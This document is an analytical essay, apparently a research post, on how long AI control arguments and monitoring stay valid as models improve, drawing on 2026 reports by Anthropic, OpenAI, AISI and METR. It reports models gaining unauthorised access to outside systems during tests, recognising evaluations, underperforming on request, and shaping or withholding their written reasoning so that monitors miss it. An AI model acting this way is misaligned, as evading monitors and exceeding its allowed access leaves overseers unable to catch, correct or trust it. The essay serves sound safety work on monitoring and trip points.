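In the August report, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand their oversight better, than researchers believe. A better understanding of oversight would reduce confidence that models cannot exploit gaps in monitoring. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company therefore intends to keep parallel lines of argument that do not depend on realistic behavioural tests, such as monitoring during deployment.

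Parallel arguments, like layered safeguards, add little if they fail together. If Anthropic had three independent arguments, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. A 2 per cent chance of a hidden problem that defeats all three would raise the total to about 2.1 per cent, and improving any one argument would barely reduce it.

Anthropic's three kinds of evidence have at least four possible problems in common:

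| Possible problem | Evidence of inability | Evidence of alignment | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises tests | Low scores may be deliberate | Good behaviour may be for show | Still works, unless the model also knows where oversight is thin |
| Its written reasoning misleads readers | Silent planning looks more limited than it is | Auditors accept false explanations | Monitors accept them too |
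| Claude models share a blind spot | Claude misgrades tests of covert ability | Claude overlooks bad behaviour in audits | Claude misses it in real use |
| Serious incidents go unnoticed | Little direct effect | Earlier models look better behaved than they were | Monitors appear to miss less than they do |

Of the three arguments, monitoring is the least weakened when a model can recognise tests. A misaligned model needs no special skill to behave well during a test, but to cause harm in real use it must also escape notice, so monitoring still gives Anthropic a chance to catch it. However, the same awareness may also help the model judge how closely it is being watched, so the monitoring argument is only partly independent of the argument from test behaviour.

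Misleading reasoning by models has already affected both alignment assessment and monitoring. In July, Anthropic stated that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It based this largely on what the models had written, and withdrew the interpretation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) after concluding that their reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read models' reasoning. These would have caught every incident except the one that worried the company most, which they would have missed because they accepted the simulation explanation. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

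This is a good reason to combine monitors that read reasoning with controls that don't. METR's advice to use several different AI models for important reviews addresses shared blind spots in a similar way.

The claim that models have limited covert ability is harder to back up with other safeguards, because much of the rest of the safety case depends on it. A METR researcher who spent weeks testing Anthropic's monitors from the inside found weaknesses, but METR (2026) concluded that current models would find them very hard to exploit because their planning would reveal the attempt. That would not hold for a model that could plan without visible reasoning. The first limitation Anthropic lists in August is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

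### An incident found seven months late

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open.

Anthropic's first review, in July, used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The review missed a set of transcripts that included this incident. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case of similar severity.

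The discovery came about six months after the February report, in which Anthropic said that its combined measures would probably detect a model that attempted many actions strongly suggestive of sabotage. Anthropic also warned that automatic monitors did not cover every internal use, so the gap is consistent with the limits it stated. A real attack is also harder to pick out during a cybersecurity exercise, where attacks are expected.

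Even so, Anthropic reports that the runs in the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and that the models never tried to conceal what they had done. The January run still went unnoticed for seven months. A low score for covert ability offers little protection where nobody is monitoring, and seven months is far too long for an argument that depends on researchers discovering sabotage soon enough to reverse it.

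The incident mainly weakens arguments that rely on a clean record. Claim 1 in February relied partly on the absence of warning signs from earlier models, and METR said it would have been less confident in its own conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The incident does not show that Opus 4.6 had a hidden goal. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that a model was pursuing anything beyond its assigned task, though it has examined the January case only briefly.

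A clean record is stronger evidence that nothing has happened when the company is more likely to detect incidents. If a company had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a serious incident, a clean record would be ten times as likely without an incident as with one. With a 30 per cent chance, it would be only about 1.4 times as likely. The chance of detection is probably closer to 90 per cent in public use, because so many people can report strange behaviour, and may be closer to 30 per cent in an unattended test run.

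Anthropic also acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. METR had suspected in March that the alignment assessment was missing things. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

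## How long does a control argument stay valid as models improve?

Between February and August 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk posed by at least three models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos 5. A control argument for Opus 4.6 would not automatically have covered Mythos 5, even with every safeguard still in place, because a safety case applies to a specific system and replacing the model changes that system.

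If a company keeps running the same model in the same job under the same monitor, better models released elsewhere do little to weaken its control argument. The argument weakens when the company puts a newer model under the old monitor or gives the old model better tools, and leading companies do both every few months.

### An old monitor and a new model

When METR hid the agents' reasoning from its monitors, an agent's chance of going unnoticed rose with the ratio of its time horizon to the monitor's:

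R = H(agent) / H(monitor)

If the monitor stays the same, R doubles each time the agent's horizon doubles. R does not change if the company improves the monitor and the agent at the same pace.

Suppose a monitor misses 5 per cent of harmful acts at launch, each doubling of R adds 4 percentage points, and the safety case allows 15 per cent. The monitor then stays within the limit for (15 − 5) / 4 = 2.5 doublings, which is 15 months if agents' horizons double every six months and 10 months if they double every four. These numbers are invented, and METR's data are too thin to show the real slope or whether the relationship is linear. But any claim that a control argument will hold for a year depends on a calculation like this.

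OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) directly compares two generations of model under one monitor. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In its standard tests, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, monitored both Astra and another copy of Sol. OpenAI asked the monitor a question about what the agent had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer, and scored the monitor on its catches and false alarms.

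| What the monitor could see | Result for Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Worse at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and outputs only | Better |
| Everything | Generally worse |

The monitor did better on Astra's actions but worse on its reasoning. Some of the improvement on actions is real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them, but OpenAI attributes some of it to flaws in the tests. Most of the decline on reasoning occurred because Astra's reasoning was shorter than its predecessor's and more often empty.

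A better monitor would not fully solve this. Monitors differ in coverage, access, judgement and response, and upgrading the AI model behind a monitor mainly improves its judgement. Even a monitor with excellent judgement can't read reasoning that the agent never wrote down.

Upgrading the monitor also creates a new problem, because the newest model is usually the best at evaluating another new model's work but is also the one whose alignment the company knows least about. An older model has a longer track record but falls further behind with each release. A company that switches to a stronger monitor has to test that monitor too, including for blind spots it shares with the agent.

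### Why the model has to need the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it produces each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps of reasoning, each building on the last, the model can complete before it writes anything. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next pass. The model therefore has to write out part of any long enough chain of reasoning, and a monitor can read that text.

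Google DeepMind's argument for monitoring reasoning depends on models needing to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Testers can measure how strong this need is by giving a model increasingly difficult problems, forbidding any written working, and finding the difficulty at which it solves only half of them. They express that difficulty as the time a skilled person would take, written here as h.

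A model has to write down some of its reasoning for any harmful plan that takes more than h of thought. If a plan takes less, a monitor that reads reasoning may find nothing, and the company has to catch the model by its actions. When h rises from 5 minutes to 30, the same monitor may also miss any plan that takes between 5 and 30 minutes of thought.

In practice, a model often writes down more of its reasoning than it needs to, so a monitor can also catch plans that the model could have made silently. But a safety case can't rely on this, because it assumes the model is trying not to be caught.

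### What AISI found in 2026

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular AI system. AISI had raised the subject in May in *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis. The May report warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. But in a personal comment on the report, Taylor, its lead author, called current oversight "pretty decent" and wrote that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things.

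AISI then began to track the relevant properties in its pre-release tests of models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

The clearest change was in what models can do without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the best model tested earlier had managed problems that take them about 6, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. AISI's first estimate, which OpenAI published in September, was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned then that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems were in its training data, and that the institute had had little time for testing.

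*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately gives a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes, on tasks that go beyond maths. The full range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite, leaving few unsolved tasks to measure it with.

The same forecasters had earlier used data up to April 2026 to predict how this ability would grow. Their median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra reached that level in September 2026. The forecast was reasonable, but a company that had used it to schedule its next safety review would have been years late.

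A 40-minute maths problem states everything the student needs, but a saboteur has to learn how a company's code and staff work, and much of that learning leaves traces in the record of actions. The 40-minute figure therefore doesn't establish which harmful plans Astra could make silently. But if a safety case written in the spring dismissed a plan as too complicated to make without writing anything down, that plan needs another look.

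AISI also reported that, against monitors that saw only actions, one pre-release model with its safeguards off succeeded undetected in 45 per cent of the runs it did not refuse, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The newest model in the comparison scored 32 per cent, so the rate does not rise with every release. Leaving out refusals makes sense because a control argument assumes that the model tries. But the model that scored 45 per cent refused 64 per cent of the time, and its rate over all runs was about 16 per cent.

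### Can a model choose what it writes?

A model that has to write out its reasoning may still have some control over what the text reveals. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and several universities published a test of this control, described in Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks includes an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords. The 13 models tested followed the instruction in between 0.1 and about 15.4 per cent of cases. This was good news for monitoring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning when openly asked to is unlikely to manage it in secret.

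The result did not last six months. OpenAI ran the question-answering part of the suite on Astra and compared models at similar lengths of reasoning, since longer reasoning is harder to control:

| Model | Share of instructions followed (reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's score is about four times the highest in the original study, though the comparison with March is rough because the earlier range was not restricted to one length. In AISI's own test, Astra scored 93 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48 per cent.

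All of these tests measure whether a model can follow an instruction, not whether it would hide anything unasked. AISI has no figures on how often models shape their reasoning in real use. Worryingly, in one OpenAI test, Astra wrote much less once it knew that a monitor was reading its reasoning, although nobody had told it to evade the monitor. A monitor with access to everything still caught every case in that test.

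Training can also affect how much a model's reasoning reveals. Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors, so that they do not learn to write harmless-looking reasoning, but this precaution may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra faced no significant direct pressure of this kind, yet the model's control over its reasoning increased during training anyway. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but has found that the increase accompanied growth in what Astra can do without written reasoning. If the two abilities do grow together, a company would have to expect both to improve in later models even if it never penalises a model's reasoning.

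### Reasons to expect monitoring to keep working

Astra has not learned to hide long reasoning. While it worked on a software task, OpenAI also gave it secret maths problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor that saw everything detected the extra work every time. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning it depends on inside ordinary, unrelated text. These results are the strongest evidence that monitoring still works for difficult plans, but the monitor was already looking for irrelevant maths.

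AISI's findings are consistent with this. 凤凰网 reports that models have difficulty shaping their reasoning over tens of thousands of words, and that the action monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated series of steps. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to disguise or that takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

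Advances that make agents more capable also make monitors more capable, and the company has advantages that the agent lacks, such as the full record of earlier runs. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, so a company could recover some of the monitorability it has lost by running a model at settings that make it reason at length. This costs more, and a model that doesn't need the extra reasoning can fill it with text that is of little use to the monitor.

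Good results from the best available monitor can overstate how well the whole system works. On one set of sabotage tasks, a monitor that OpenAI had built for those tasks and allowed to raise many false alarms missed almost nothing. The system OpenAI uses in daily operation has to be more selective, and it sometimes rated a case too low to page the security team. OpenAI expects its priority ratings to improve, but until they do, a safety case should use the figure for the operational system.

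### Deciding in advance when the argument ends

A control argument can expire safely if the company has decided beforehand which measurements would end it. Take the invented company from earlier, which covers 90 per cent of harmful acts, detects 95 per cent of those and responds in time to 98 per cent of what it detects, so that about 16 per cent get through. Suppose its safety case allows 20 per cent. With coverage and response unchanged, detection can fall no lower than

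0.80 / (0.90 × 0.98) = 0.907

or about 91 per cent. That figure is a trip point: below it, the case no longer holds. A trip point for one safeguard depends on the others, however. If coverage slipped to 85 per cent, even the original detection rate of 95 per cent would let 21 per cent through. The company needs a limit for the combined figure as well as for each part.

The company also needs enough data to tell which side of the trip point the monitor is on. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 planted attacks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 89 to 98 per cent, which includes the trip point. If it catches 380 of 400, the interval runs from about 92 to 97 per cent, and the company can be fairly sure that the monitor is good enough. If a system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, the company should judge the monitor by the lower end of the interval.

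Catch rates show a problem only once the monitor has begun to fail. Measurements of the model's abilities can give earlier warning, and a company could combine the two in a list like this one, where the figures are again only examples:

| Measurement | Trip point | What the company does at once |
|---|---|---|
| Planted attacks that the operational monitor catches | Below 91% | Returns to the previous model |
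| Difficulty of tasks the model does without writing | Reaches the planning needed for the easiest severe harm in the case | Stops counting the reasoning monitor as a safeguard against that harm |
| Control over reasoning, on a named test and at a fixed length | Above 20% | Retests the monitor on reasoning that the model has tried to disguise |
| Agent activity for which the monitor has readable reasoning | Below 99% | Pauses the rest |

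The choice of test can determine whether a model stays within a limit. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 16 per cent of instructions about its reasoning on OpenAI's test and 48 per cent on AISI's, so with a limit of 20 per cent it would pass the first and fail the second. A company that didn't name the test in advance could pick the one its model passed after seeing the results.

Readable reasoning can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities. Outside users often receive only a summary of a model's reasoning. When AISI tested Astra through the interface customers use, up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity runs. A customer's monitor that relied on the summaries would have lost most of its evidence, while OpenAI's internal monitors, which read the full reasoning, would have been unaffected.

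### Retesting, and whether the model can spoil the test

Tying the tests to events is safer than running them on a fixed schedule. A review every six months would have missed the change between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra for five months if Astra had arrived a month after the last review. The company should retest before it uses a new model or a newly trained version of an old one, even if the use is only internal. It should also retest whenever it changes the monitor's model, instructions or alarm level, gives the agent new tools or permissions, or changes how much of the agent's reasoning the monitor receives. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it, followed by a period of restricted access.

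The trip points may be unreliable if the model can influence the results. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could underperform on request without its monitors detecting it. The company writes that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". A model that held back would seem to need written reasoning more than it does, and to have less control over that reasoning than it has. Both errors would keep the company's early warnings from triggering.

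OpenAI also asked Astra to make itself look more or less monitorable. Astra could lower its measured monitorability but seemed unable to raise it. This is only mildly reassuring, because a scheming model would not need to look better than normal in the tests. It could behave normally there and make itself less monitorable in real use.

Planted attacks are less exposed to this problem. People or another AI model can write them, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agent under test makes an effort. But they may not resemble what the agent would do, and a monitor's miss rate can depend heavily on how the testers produced the attempts. A company should therefore count a bad result on either kind of test as crossing the limit, and require good results on both before it keeps the model in use. This still involves a good deal of guesswork, because many monitoring techniques are new and AISI's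 *Technical primer* (2026) describes their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

### What to fall back on

A trip point is of little use if the company has no acceptable way to act on it. The mildest fallback is to give the model less access. An agent that can't reach the production servers can't sabotage them, however well it hides, and the company can still use it for work where mistakes are easy to reverse. OpenAI did something similar when some internal work with Astra did not meet its new safeguards. It paused that work until the teams complied. OpenAI also has no plans to offer a setting that turns off Astra's written reasoning. Such a setting would leave monitors with only Astra's actions to check.

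Restricting a model's access makes it less useful, and some jobs require that access. For those jobs, a company can go back to the previous model, whose control argument still holds if nothing else has changed. The company has to make this switch for internal use as well as public release.

The remaining option is to argue that the model would not try to cause harm. OpenAI already tends toward this argument, and calls alignment the main way to prevent harm from a model in wide external use. As evidence, it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

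But these counts come from a monitor, and Astra is harder to monitor. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42 per cent of Astra's, the two models would have behaved equally badly. Detection is unlikely to have fallen that far for acts such as deleting data, which are visible in the record of actions, so Astra probably did behave better. The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, for the same reason that the company needs the fallback. Apollo Research, an outside tester, did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence either way, partly because the model often remarked that it was being evaluated.

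An alignment argument can therefore replace a control argument only if its evidence would still hold after the monitors fail. Audits that read the model's reasoning don't meet this condition when that reasoning has become less informative. Studying the model's internal activity might meet it, and OpenAI is looking into this. A company that waits until its monitors fail before starting this work will probably have no alignment argument ready, and would have to restrict or withdraw the model.

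OpenAI has made a similar commitment, that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. It has not published the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it or whether the next model has crossed it.

Competition makes it easier for a company to relax a limit it has not published. In July 2025, about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI and Google, described readable reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety (TNW, 2026). In the dispute that followed Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". A company that withdraws a capable model because its monitors have fallen behind puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals keep deploying theirs. If several companies published the same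 measurements and limits, each could at least see whether the others were keeping to the limits.
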